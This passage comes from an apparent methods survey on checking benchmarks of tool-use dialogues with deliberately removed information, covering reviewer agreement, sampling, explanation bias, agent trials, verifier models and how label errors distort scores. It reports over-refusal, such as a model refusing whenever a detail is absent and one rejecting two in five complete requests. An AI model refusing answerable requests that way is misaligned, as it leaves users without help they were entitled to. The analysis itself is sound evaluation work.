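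Percentage agreement can mislead when most edits are good. Suppose two reviewers check 100 corrupted dialogues. Both keep 70, both reject 10, and each keeps 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the dialogues, and each reviewer keeps 80%. But two reviewers who each kept 80% at random would both keep a dialogue 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

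Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the reviewers could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. A kappa of 0.375 is low for people whose job is to find bad edits. Of the 30 dialogues that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 10.

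Kappa also depends on how many items are bad. If the reviewers both kept 40 items, both rejected 40 and disagreed on 20, with each rejecting 10 of those, they would again agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. It's therefore best to publish the counts, so that readers can work out either measure.

Shi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.519 between two of them who judged 300 edited mathematics problems. They write that they reached this figure by resolving their disagreements through discussion. But kappa would be 1 if they had settled every disagreement, so 0.519 presumably describes their judgements before the discussion.

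If each reviewer accepted about 77% of the problems, the average of the final rates for o3-mini and GPT-4o, a kappa of 0.519 means that they agreed on about 83% of the problems and disagreed on about one in six. By the same average, they eventually judged 23% faulty, so they disagreed on nearly as many problems as they rejected. The 86.93% success rate for o3-mini is therefore far less exact than it looks. The 20-point gap between the two models is more trustworthy, because the same people judged both.

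### Who is able to judge

Shi and colleagues thought crowd workers were unsuitable for this job because it can take advanced mathematics to tell whether an edited competition problem is unanswerable.

One of their examples shows how easily a reviewer could go wrong. In the original, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the others is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The edit removes the condition that the list starts with 1. A solver who tries 18 integers will find that 27 to 44 works if the erased number is 37. One of the models Shi and colleagues tested gave this answer.

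But the integers from 18 to 52 without 21 have the same average, as do those from 10 to 61 without 40 and those from 1 to 69 without 7, which is the original solution. The edited problem is unanswerable because four different answers fit. A reviewer who stopped after finding the first answer would have rejected a good edit. Even the response that Shi and colleagues print as correct gives a wrong reason, that infinitely many combinations are possible.

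Reviewing tool-use dialogues requires less mathematics but a lot of technical reading. On average, a ToolBench item in Yang and colleagues' removal set comes with about 4,100 characters of API descriptions, more than ten times the length of the user's message. A reviewer without a technical background might not realize that one API supplies the token another needs, so it was sensible to have computer scientists decide which requests remained solvable.

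Reviewers who know API-Bank well may not be the best judges of naturalness. After reading hundreds of its dialogues, they may stop noticing that few people would talk to an assistant that way. A builder could instead ask ordinary users of assistants whether a corrupted dialogue sounds like something they might say, much as Putri and Oh relied on native speakers. These users wouldn't need to see the APIs.

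### Reading everything or reading a sample

If GPT-4 and the tool-swapping program each altered every instance once, Yang and colleagues' reviewers had 2,428 items to read. At a minute per item, each reviewer would need about 40 hours to read them all.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked a random 50 of their 1,500 rewritten problem reports. They looked at whether each rewrite left out the intended categories of information, kept the rest and still passed for a real GitHub report. They don't report how many met these requirements.

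Finding no faults in 50 randomly chosen rewrites would rule out, at 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 5.8%, so about 87 of the 1,500 rewrites could still be faulty. If a share p of all the rewrites is faulty, the probability that 50 random ones contain no fault is roughly (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. A single fault in the sample would raise the limit to about 9%, or 137 rewrites. To lower the limit to 1%, a builder would have to check about 300 rewrites and find no faults.

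The rewrite that Vijayvargiya and colleagues print in full suggests that a perfect result was unlikely. It's the report about data storage from which GPT-5 also deleted a warning to users. GPT-5 was allowed to hide the expected behaviour, the version details and the external references, but it had to keep all the other information, and by that standard this rewrite looks faulty. It removed the names of two pieces of the software, so that "Table" became "the tabular container", a phrase a developer would hardly use. It also turned a concrete plan for changing the code into an open question about whether the change was needed.

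A more basic limitation is that sampling only estimates how many items are faulty, and the faulty items that nobody read stay in the benchmark. More than 40% of the removals failed, so Yang and colleagues would still have had to read the rest after checking a sample.

Shi and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used a sample to choose between o3-mini and GPT-4o, then apparently trained models on o3-mini's edits without checking each one, and reserved human-verified problems for testing. This is reasonable because some wrong labels in training data may do little harm, but a wrong label in a test makes a correct response count as a mistake.

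If a builder relies on a sample, it's better to sample each kind of source separately. API-Bank removals survived 15 percentage points more often than ToolBench removals, so a single combined rate would have been wrong for both.

### A stricter procedure

Liu and Han had only 231 BFCL pairs to check and could afford more care. For each pair, they read the state of the simulated environment, the dialogue, both versions of the turn, the user's next message, the list of tools and the reference calls. They then answered the same questions every time:

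- Does the dialogue state or logically imply the missing value?
- Does the reference call need the missing value or function?
- Does the user also ask for an action that doesn't depend on what is missing?
- Does the complete version contain adequate information, and is its reference answer sound?

The question about the complete version is worth copying because Yang and colleagues' reasons for rejection all concern the corrupted dialogue. A reviewer following their rules would have no reason to discard a pair whose source was already unsolvable.

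Liu and Han published every ruling with a written reason, so outsiders can dispute individual cases. They kept five close calls as valid. In one, the user's request, read literally, doesn't name the file to move. In three others, the assistant could only log in without the missing function, and Liu and Han do not count logging in as an action. Someone with a stricter view of logins can find and remove those three pairs.

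They also read pairs a second time and revised six of their 231 first rulings. Three went from valid to construction error, one from compound request to construction error, and two from compound request to valid. The first reading had therefore found only four of the eight construction errors on the final list. This is the best evidence in these studies that one careful reading isn't enough, even with fixed questions and knowledgeable reviewers.

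Liu and Han read no model outputs while making these rulings. A reviewer who knows that a strong model acted on an incomplete turn may be tempted to rule that the turn was complete, and the benchmark would then not count the model's error.

Model outputs can still help find suspicious items. To compile their separate list of 31 faulty BFCL items, Liu and Han first picked out 151 items that all the strong models had failed, and 27 of these were faulty. However, this method can't find a wrong label that some strong model satisfies. People found the other four faulty items by reading through 100 items.

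Liu and Han don't report how many people made the rulings or how often they agreed. The written reasons partly make up for this because readers can judge whether they are convincing, but the reasons don't show how often another reviewer would have ruled differently.

### What reviewers see before they decide

GPT-4 explains why an edit should work before making it, which could also bias reviewers who read the explanation. Yang and colleagues don't say whether their reviewers did. The reviewers did know the intended label, because it was the same for every removal. They discarded about 42% of the removals, so they weren't simply approving whatever GPT-4 produced, but knowing the label could still have influenced them in close cases.

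None of the studies discussed here tests this on corrupted dialogues, but some test it on similar tasks. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's choices as suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions but did not save time.

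The suggestions also made the workers agree more with one another. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without help, and 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. So if two reviewers read GPT-4's explanation before judging an edit, their kappa may be high only because the same text influenced them both. The effect is probably smaller for corrupted dialogues, because choosing themes is quite subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist the suggestions better than crowd workers do.

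Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied a task with clearer right answers. Participants checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. To check each detail, participants had the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation of why it was right.

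Participants who saw the explanation were less likely to notice errors. Those given three paragraphs judged about as well as those given the full article, and worked faster. Some of the explanations pointed out that a detail was wrong, which should have made the errors easier to catch. Consistently one-sided explanations might therefore have done more harm. These results suggest giving reviewers of dialogues the deleted words and the relevant parameter descriptions instead of GPT-4's justification for the edit.

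Explanations may not always be harmful, though. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high school graduates judge a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Five groups of 25 participants each saw different material with the answers. The shares of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

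| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The figures support this only weakly, because the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by 2. The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. Still, a builder could, with little effort, ask a model to argue that a corrupted dialogue is solvable. The argument might point a reviewer to a default value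 or an earlier mention they had overlooked.

Arguments can also change people's minds about what is plausible, which matters for judging naturalness. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that many people share a bedroom. Arguments against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.1 points in one set of questions and 1.4 in another. Arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by nearly half a point.

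Palta and colleagues took the ratings made without arguments from an earlier study, so part of the difference may have other causes. But the drop of more than a point is large, and knowing where people listen to the radio takes no special training. Similarly, explaining why a user might prefer not to name a symptom could make a doubtful dialogue seem acceptable.

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the model's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label speakers' attributes in several languages, annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own. The labels still helped them notice things they had missed, for example that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" may be a vegetarian. A reviewer of corrupted dialogues could likewise record a judgement, then read GPT-4's explanation and note any change of mind.

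If every dialogue under review is corrupted, reviewers know the intended label. A builder can hide it by mixing in source dialogues and asking, for each item, whether the assistant can fulfil the request. The source dialogues also help in judging naturalness, because they show how often reviewers find fault with unedited dialogues.

### People who did not know the label

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test, but they wanted a human score to compare with the models' scores, not a check on their own labels. They paid nine people with relevant academic backgrounds $10 each to judge 20 API-Bank items, using the same yes-or-no question the models answered. Half of the 180 items were complete and half were incomplete. The participants judged 146 items correctly (81.11%), and they were equally accurate whether information had been removed or tools had been swapped.

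Yang and colleagues also report F1 scores, which depend on how the errors divide between complete and incomplete items. If each type of edit accounted for 90 items, evenly balanced, the published scores imply this division:

| Type of edit | Incomplete items judged correctly | Complete items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Removed information | 37 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Swapped tool | 31 of 45 | 42 of 45 |

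In the group with removed information, participants thought the assistant could fulfil 8 of the 45 corrupted requests. The two reviewers may have missed that some of these were still solvable. In other cases, the participant may have overlooked a missing password.

More surprisingly, participants thought that the assistant could not fulfil 9 of the 45 source requests, even though GPT-4 had removed nothing from them. Some of these requests may have been defective from the start, and the review rules would not have caught that. It is also easy to misjudge a complete dialogue, for instance by not noticing that the assistant can get the alarm token itself.

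The study can't separate human errors from doubtful labels, because only one person judged each item and a "yes" or "no" doesn't show why they chose it. Human error probably explains most of the 19%, since these items had already passed a review and the rates of wrong labels in SQuAD 2.0 and among BFCL's removed values were only 6–7%. But this is a guess based on other datasets.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with models. GPT-4 scored 89% on API-Bank and the participants scored 81%, but the participants' score comes from 90 items and has a margin of error of about eight points either way. It also reflects how carefully nine people read API descriptions for $10, and may be a poor guide to how well a motivated expert would do.

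A more informative version would have three people judge each item and briefly explain every "no". The authors could then reread any item where all three contradicted the label, while a lone contradiction would more likely be a slip. Yang and colleagues paid 50 cents per judgement, so three judgements on each of the 710 removals would have cost $1,065.

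## Automatic checks and what they can replace

Yang and colleagues could read all of GPT-4's edits because the dialogues were short. Tasks for agents are longer, and a model can edit them much faster than people can check the results. For the MCP-Atlas part of *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues generated 666 edited tasks from 222 originals. At ten minutes per task, one reviewer would need 111 hours to read them all once.

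Reviewers also find it hard to predict what a capable agent will work out on its own, especially over many steps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which reuses 84 of the *LHAW* tasks, reports runs of up to 49 actions in the simulated company and up to 121 in code repair. In one edit, Pu and colleagues removed the position from an instruction to write a job description for a new graduate software engineer. The edited instruction looks unanswerable, and the record of the edit includes the question a good agent should ask. But the agent succeeded in every trial, presumably because the rest of the instruction or the files pointed to the right job.

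### Letting agents attempt the task

Pu and colleagues run an agent three times on each edited task and note which of the original task's checks each attempt passes. The results determine the task's class:

- outcome-critical: every attempt fails
- divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, but the results vary
- benign: every attempt succeeds
- new task: every attempt fails the original checks in the same way, but the shared result fulfils the edited request

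A language model decides whether an edit has created a new task, like the request for all users.

Of the 233 edits made by deletion to 13 TheAgentCompany tasks, Pu and colleagues classed 146 as outcome-critical, 54 as divergent, 15 as benign and 18 as new tasks. They discarded the new tasks and chose the benchmark's items from the rest.

Such trials are useful mainly because they let a reader observe what an agent can infer instead of guessing. When an agent succeeds, a reviewer can also check the record of the run to see where the agent got the missing value. If the value came from a permitted source, the request is answerable.

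A failure proves much less. If an agent guesses the missing value correctly one time in five, it will fail three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%. About half of such edits would therefore be classified as outcome-critical and half as divergent, purely by chance. The agent would need 14 attempts to bring the probability of no success below 5%.

A lucky success also doesn't make the request answerable, since the agent still had to guess. Many divergent tasks may therefore be good unanswerable items. Three lucky guesses in a row are rare at this rate (0.8%), so the benign class is more reliable. A task can still be misclassified as benign if an agent makes the same guess every time and the guess happens to be right, as with the model that always picks the most common stock symbol.

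An agent may also fail because the task was too hard for it even before the edit. Pu and colleagues therefore chose tasks that agents can do when nothing is missing. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, they required three reference models to each solve the complete task at least once in three attempts. This rules out hopeless tasks, but an agent that solves a complete task only one time in three will still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time. When that happens, a harmless edit would look outcome-critical.

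The answer is weaker for TheAgentCompany, because agents completed so few of its tasks that Pu and colleagues accepted any task on which the reference models passed at least half of the checks on average. They chose 13 tasks, including 4 that no reference model ever fully solved. An edit to one of those 4 was almost certain to count as outcome-critical or a new task, whatever it removed. The final benchmark has 40 outcome-critical tasks from TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Flash had solved 63% of their complete versions, and the other four models had solved about half.

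The classes also depend on which agent ran the trials. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical tasks and all of the divergent and benign ones, as one would expect if its own attempts had determined the classes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 tasks without being able to ask anyone. Either it found the missing details or guessed well, or GPT-5.2 had failed for other reasons. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* nevertheless keeps the original classes when testing several models, and describes "outcome-critical" tasks as those where the missing information causes failure.

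Two controls would make the trials more convincing. One is to run the same agent on the complete task the same number of times, as Huang and colleagues do for every combination of task, model and harness. The other is to give the missing detail back. No model solved more than 14% of the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks on its own, but models solved roughly 40% to 75% when they could ask a simulated user. The missing detail was evidently the main obstacle in many of these tasks. On TheAgentCompany, being able to ask raised success only from 2–15% to 15–20%, so many of those failures probably had other causes, such as poor questions or the difficulty of the task.

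### Asking a second model

A builder can also have a second model, called a verifier, read each edit and judge whether the request is still answerable. This costs less than running an agent three times, and it works for short dialogues that have no files or websites to explore.

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used a verifier for questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The unanswerable questions are about things the game's wiki first described after March 2025, and the assistant can search only earlier pages. For example, a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour gives, but the old pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model, Qwen3.5, wrote the questions. For each check, another model, Gemma 4, read the ten most relevant old passages and rejected the question if they stated or implied the answer.

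People then reviewed all the unanswerable questions that the verifier had accepted. They found none that the old pages could answer, but they dropped 21 that were malformed. One was about a creeper, a monster in the game, wielding a diamond sword, which creepers can't do. Thakur and colleagues replaced the 21 with spare questions that had passed the same checks. The finished benchmark has 300 unanswerable questions, so about 7% of those the verifier accepted were malformed.

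The absence of answerable questions is weak evidence of the verifier's ability, because the dates already prevented most of them. An old page is unlikely to describe an item that did not yet exist, so Gemma mainly had to catch new pages that repeated old facts. Deleting a password from a dialogue gives no similar protection against answerable questions. The malformed questions are better evidence of how the verifier performs. Gemma was instructed to check what the passages and the player's story revealed, but not whether the situation made sense, and it accepted questions that made no sense.

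A verifier may also fail to see why a good item is unanswerable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by giving the verifier a hint. For the mathematical part of the UnsolvableQA dataset, a DeepSeek model planned a contradiction for a competition problem, and the problem was then rewritten to include it. DeepSeek-R1 first looked for the flaw unaided. If it found nothing, it received the plan and judged the problem again.

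Without the hint about the intended flaw, Peng and colleagues would probably have lost many good problems. When they tested another DeepSeek model on the 47 unsolvable competition problems in the finished test set, it recognized only 40% of them. But a model that knows the intended flaw may accept it too readily, even if the problem's wording doesn't contain the contradiction. People who read a model's justification make a similar mistake, so Peng and colleagues checked the test set by hand.

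For dialogues, a safer check would name the missing value and have the verifier attempt to recover it, similar to Lu and colleagues' check. The verifier's task would then be to refute the label instead of confirming it.

Builders should also test the verifier on cases where they know the answer, such as a mix of source and corrupted dialogues. *VeRA* (2026) describes a similar test for mathematics problems whose answers come from a program. A judging model receives the program's answer twice and altered answers three times, in random order, and the problem passes if the model classifies at least four of the five correctly. On 50 problems that people had also judged, this rule accepted one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five to be correct accepted no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones.

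### Errors that models share

A second model adds little if it misses the same problems as the first. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used four models from different companies to try to reduce this risk. Each model edited questions and their accompanying passages, mostly to make refusal the correct response, and an edit was kept only if all four models approved it. An expert read 180 of the remaining edits from each of two benchmarks and still rejected about 7% in one and 12% in the other.

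This is more than one might hope for. Suppose 20% of the edits are faulty, and each verifier approves every good edit and half of the faulty ones. If the verifiers err independently, only one in 16 faulty edits will pass all four, and about 1.5% of the surviving edits will be faulty. If they all make the same mistakes, about 11% of the surviving edits will be faulty. The expert's figures are closer to 11%, which suggests that the verifiers shared many errors, although the expert may also have been stricter about wording.

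Leniency is another possible explanation. One of the four, Amazon's Nova Pro, approved at least 99% of every model's edits, so its vote had little effect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) argues that a verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human work it saves. The saving depends on how differently the verifier treats good and bad items. If 95% of edits are good, a model that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

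Muhamed and colleagues also conclude that models favour their own work, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On one benchmark, the four models approved 91% of their own edits on average and 82% of one another's. Some of this gap arises because Nova Pro produced the weakest edits and approved almost everything. Without Nova Pro, the gap falls from nine percentage points to about five. Using a different model as the verifier is still sensible.

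The verifiers often disagreed about which edits to reject, with kappas between 0.06 and 0.44 on one benchmark. They could still share errors, because models that reject different edits can all miss the same fault.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a verifier from another company may become less independent as models improve. Switching to a different kind of automatic grader may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between one such kind and language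 models.

Models may sometimes reach this agreement because they are right and the answer key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. A verifier with access to sources checked 998 of these questions and judged about 24% of the keys mistaken. Two people reviewed 50 of the verifier's decisions and confirmed 46. Similarly, if several models fill in the same supposedly removed value in a corrupted dialogue, the dialogue may still contain it.

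### Building the gap into the problem

If a program builds a problem from a formal structure, it can remove a fact and prove that the problem can no longer be answered. *TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) does this for arithmetic problems about food prices. In one problem, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. One scrambled egg therefore costs (2 × 14 − 4) / 3 = $8, and the sandwich costs 3 × 8 − 13 = $11. The program deletes the sentence that links the eggs to the burgers. The sandwich would then cost $5 if an egg costs $6, or $8 if an egg costs $7.

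The method works for every problem of this kind, so nobody has to check whether the altered problem is still solvable. It works because the prices form a tree. One sentence states a price, each of the others is an equation linking two prices, and only one chain of equations leads from the stated price to any other. Removing an equation from the chain that leads to the price asked for leaves that price in a separate group of k prices joined by only k − 1 equations. Every equation gives both of its prices a non-zero coefficient, so one price in the group can take any value, and the others change with it.

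The program can produce any number of matched pairs and control how hard they are. In problems with a chain of eight links, GPT-4o made up an answer more than 60% of the time when the cut was near the middle, but less than half the time when it was near either end.

Peng and colleagues get similar guarantees for the puzzles in UnsolvableQA. In a maze, for instance, a program blocks a point that every route passes through, then searches the whole maze to confirm that no route remains.

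Part of this approach would work for tool use. The alarm dialogue has a similar chain, from password to token to alarm. A program with a machine-readable list of what each API needs and returns could confirm that no remaining API supplies the password. It would also have rejected deleting the number of GUIDs, since that parameter is optional.

However, the proof covers only the listed sources. In Ouyang's problems, nothing outside the text determines the price of a sandwich, but in a dialogue the assistant may infer a value from common knowledge or another detail, or use a default that the user may not want. Judging such cases is the hard part of human review, and a program cannot do it from API descriptions alone.

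Ouyang's program fills in templates, which preserves the proof but produces unnatural sentences like the one about eggs and burgers. A language model could make the text more natural, but it might also mention the missing value or drop a second one, and then the proof would no longer apply. In *VeRA*, a program computes the correct answers, but an expert still audits the worded problems.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the most common source of the wrong labels it examined was the way builders had constructed or verified the items. In one example, builders inserted an error on purpose and assumed that the result must be worse. This is a reason not to trust construction rules too much. Mistakes in the original benchmarks also carried over into later ones, and a proof about the removed detail would not reveal those mistakes.

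### Which faults each check can find

The checks differ most in what they can do about unnatural dialogues:

| Check | Still solvable | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trials | Can reveal it when an agent succeeds; failures prove little | No |
| Verifier model | Finds many cases, but may share the editing model's errors | Only if asked, and with uncertain reliability |
| Formal construction | Prevents it for the sources in the formal structure | No |
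| Human review | Finds many cases, but is less reliable for long tasks | Yes |

Automatic checks can therefore take over much of the search for cases that are still solvable. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least compute, where a program searches for leftover copies of the removed value and checks whether the parameter is required. A verifier can then try to recover the value, and agents can attempt the tasks that involve files or websites. Human reviewers would have fewer edits to read, and when an agent succeeded, they could start from the steps it took to reach the answer.

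People should still read every item that goes into the test. An agent can fail as easily on "Make sure all cell values are in their cells" as on a sentence that a user might write, so trials would let both into the benchmark. A verifier can judge wording if instructed to, but models may not be reliable judges of how people talk, since they behave so differently from real users when they play them.

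People may also notice cases that are still solvable but that agent trials miss. Pu and colleagues give an edited version of their payroll task that no longer tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings. It still names the attendance and salary files and asks for a spreadsheet with a column called "Total Earnings". A reader can see at once what to calculate, but a trial would show that the task is still solvable only if the agent completed the rest of it.

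## What a score on corrupted dialogues shows

Reviewers read the dialogues in a benchmark, but most people who use the benchmark see only the scores. Suppose a model responds to half of the corrupted dialogues as if nothing were missing. The obvious conclusion is that it often fails to notice missing information. This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The assistant could have fulfilled the request in the source dialogue.
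2. It can't fulfil the request in the corrupted dialogue.
3. The two dialogues differ only in the missing detail.
4. The recorded response shows whether the model noticed the gap.
5. The edits stand for omissions that real users make.

The last premise is necessary only for predictions about real users. Even without it, a low score can show that the model missed these particular gaps, provided the other four premises hold.

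### Faulty sources and unintended changes

Yang and colleagues largely assumed that the source requests were answerable, since their review rules covered only the corrupted dialogues. The main test wouldn't reveal an unanswerable source request either, because the models only say whether a call would work and never make one.

If a source request was impossible from the start, a careful model that answers "no" to both versions scores only 50% on the pair, because the benchmark marks its answer to the source as wrong. A careless model that answers "yes" to both also scores 50%, so faulty sources make careful and careless models look more alike. Builders can reduce the problem by first checking that some model can complete the source task, as Pu and colleagues did for MCP-Atlas.

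Unintended changes are easier to find, because a program can compare the two versions. Liu and Han required the reference calls in each BFCL pair to match turn for turn, and every user message before the incomplete turn to match character for character. Of 380 pairs, 15 failed this test: six had different calls, and nine had changes to the earlier dialogue. Liu and Han dropped all 15, because the unintended change could explain any difference in a model's behavior.

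The same kind of check would suit GPT-4's edits. GPT-4 was supposed to remove information, so a program could flag any word in the corrupted dialogue that doesn't appear in the same place in the source. It would have flagged the words "prefer not to specify" in a user's reply about a symptom, since GPT-4 presumably invented that reply.

Even when two dialogues match, the model can reach the incomplete turn in different situations, because in a conversation with several turns its own earlier calls can differ between the two runs. Liu and Han therefore repeated their analysis using only pairs in which the model's earlier calls were identical. This left between 128 and 212 pairs per model, and the best and worst models stayed the same.

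### What label errors do to a score

Corrupted dialogues that are still solvable do more harm than faulty source dialogues, because they can reward the wrong behaviour. If a benchmark has 100 source dialogues and 100 corrupted ones, and 20 of the corrupted ones are still solvable, a perfect model makes the correct call in those 20 and is marked wrong each time. A model that refuses whenever a detail is absent, even one the request doesn't need, gets full marks.

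| Model | Source (100) | Unanswerable (80) | Still solvable (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 80 | 0 | 90% |
| Refuses whenever a detail is absent | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Always makes a call | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

More generally, if a share e of the corrupted dialogues is still solvable and the set has as many source dialogues as corrupted ones, a perfect model scores 1 − e/2. At the 6% error rate among BFCL's removed values, it would score 97%. Yang and colleagues discarded about 42% of GPT-4's removals. If all of those dialogues were still solvable, a perfect model would have scored 79% on the unreviewed set.

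Label errors therefore matter most when good models have similar scores. If a perfect model would score 97%, a model at 99% isn't necessarily better than one at 96%. Label errors matter less for the weaker models that builders usually test, since those models make many mistakes of their own. When Liu and Han removed the eight construction errors from their 231 pairs, every model's score rose by less than a point.

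Label errors also cannot explain very low scores. GPT-4 scored 57% on the ToolBench removals, and a perfect model would score that low only if about 86% of the corrupted dialogues were still solvable.

### Answering "yes" too often

Yang and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. On the API-Bank removals, GPT-4 was 89.47% accurate without examples. It identified nearly nine in ten corrupted dialogues and wrongly rejected about one in ten source dialogues. Most of the smaller models scored between 50% and 65%, not much better than guessing.

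On ToolBench, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 57.05%, mostly because it said "yes" to 91% of the dialogues when the right share was about half. Accuracy hides this kind of bias. Yang and colleagues also report F1 scores, and together the two figures show roughly how each model divided its mistakes, assuming equal numbers of source and corrupted dialogues:

| Model | Accuracy on ToolBench removals | Corrupted dialogues caught | Source dialogues wrongly rejected |
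|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 62% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 85% | 42% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B have similar accuracy but would behave very differently as assistants. Llama caught far more of the gaps, but it would also refuse two in five users whose requests were complete, unless many of the source dialogues were faulty. Judged only on corrupted dialogues, Llama would look much better.

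GPT-4's low score partly reflects how readily it said "yes", as well as what it could detect. After seeing four examples, two complete and two incomplete, it said "yes" to 73% of the ToolBench dialogues and its accuracy rose to 66%. The examples contained no information about the APIs in the test items. They probably showed GPT-4 that "no" was often the right answer and what counted as a reason to say it.

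Compound requests may also have contributed, because a model that can fulfill one part of a ToolBench request might reasonably answer "yes" even though it has detected that it can't fulfill another.

### Whether the response shows that the model noticed

A yes-or-no question also tells the model what to check, which users of an assistant don't do. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on API-Bank, in which the model simply continued the conversation. They counted a tool call as "yes" and the absence of one as "no".

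GPT-4 did somewhat worse this way. Its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.8% on removals and from 87.9% to 80.5% on swapped tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and improved slightly on removals, from 56% to 60%. The small drop for GPT-4 on removals understates how often its answer changed. Its two answers agreed on only 88% of the dialogues, so for about one in eight, its answer depended on how the researchers asked.

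A model can also correctly answer "no" for the wrong reason. In one dialogue, a user asks for historical events without giving the date that the API requires. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly said that it couldn't make the call, but wrongly explained that no API for historical events was available. An assistant with this misunderstanding would tell the user that it couldn't help instead of asking for the date.

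When Yang and colleagues had models explain their decisions, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 52 removals and gave a valid reason for 48% of them. GPT-4 recognised 273 and gave a valid reason for all but one. GPT-4 also judged both models' explanations, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts on GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 82. The 48% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 explanations and GPT-4 is sometimes wrong as a judge, but it is low enough to show that many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers weren't evidence of understanding.

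Another experiment shows that a model can appear to notice a gap when it is reacting to something else. Yang and colleagues took 100 corrupted API-Bank dialogues and their sources, added the result of an earlier API call, and again asked whether the model could fulfil the request. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Situation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
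| Detail missing, call failed | 96 | 86 | 97 | 96 |
| Detail missing, call succeeded with an invented value | 7 | 67 | 45 | 79 |
| Nothing missing, call failed | 13 | 99 | 51 | 91 |

Testing only the first situation would have made GPT-3.5 Turbo look excellent. Its results in the other two suggest that it mostly answered "no" after an error and "yes" after a success, regardless of what the user had provided. Even GPT-4 accepted a third of the successful calls that used an invented value.

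### Testing the model that made the edits

GPT-4 made the removals and was then tested on them, which could have given it an unfair advantage. It removed details that it had identified as essential, so it might be unusually good at detecting their absence. Other models might have failed on gaps that GPT-4 would never have created.

Other studies have found this kind of bias. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models can show self-bias on mathematics and language tests they generated themselves, although some models did worse on model-generated tests in general. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that models ranked their own translations first when they both wrote the test texts and judged the results. The bias was smaller when a model only wrote the texts. Yang and colleagues' main test resembles this milder case because a fixed label decides whether an answer is right. People had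 also reviewed every edit.

The swapped tools allow a rough check, since a program chose them without GPT-4. If GPT-4 benefited from testing on its own edits, it should do better relative to other models on removals than on swaps. These are the accuracies without examples, in percent:

| Items | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, swapped tool | 87.9 | 86.0 | 79.1 |
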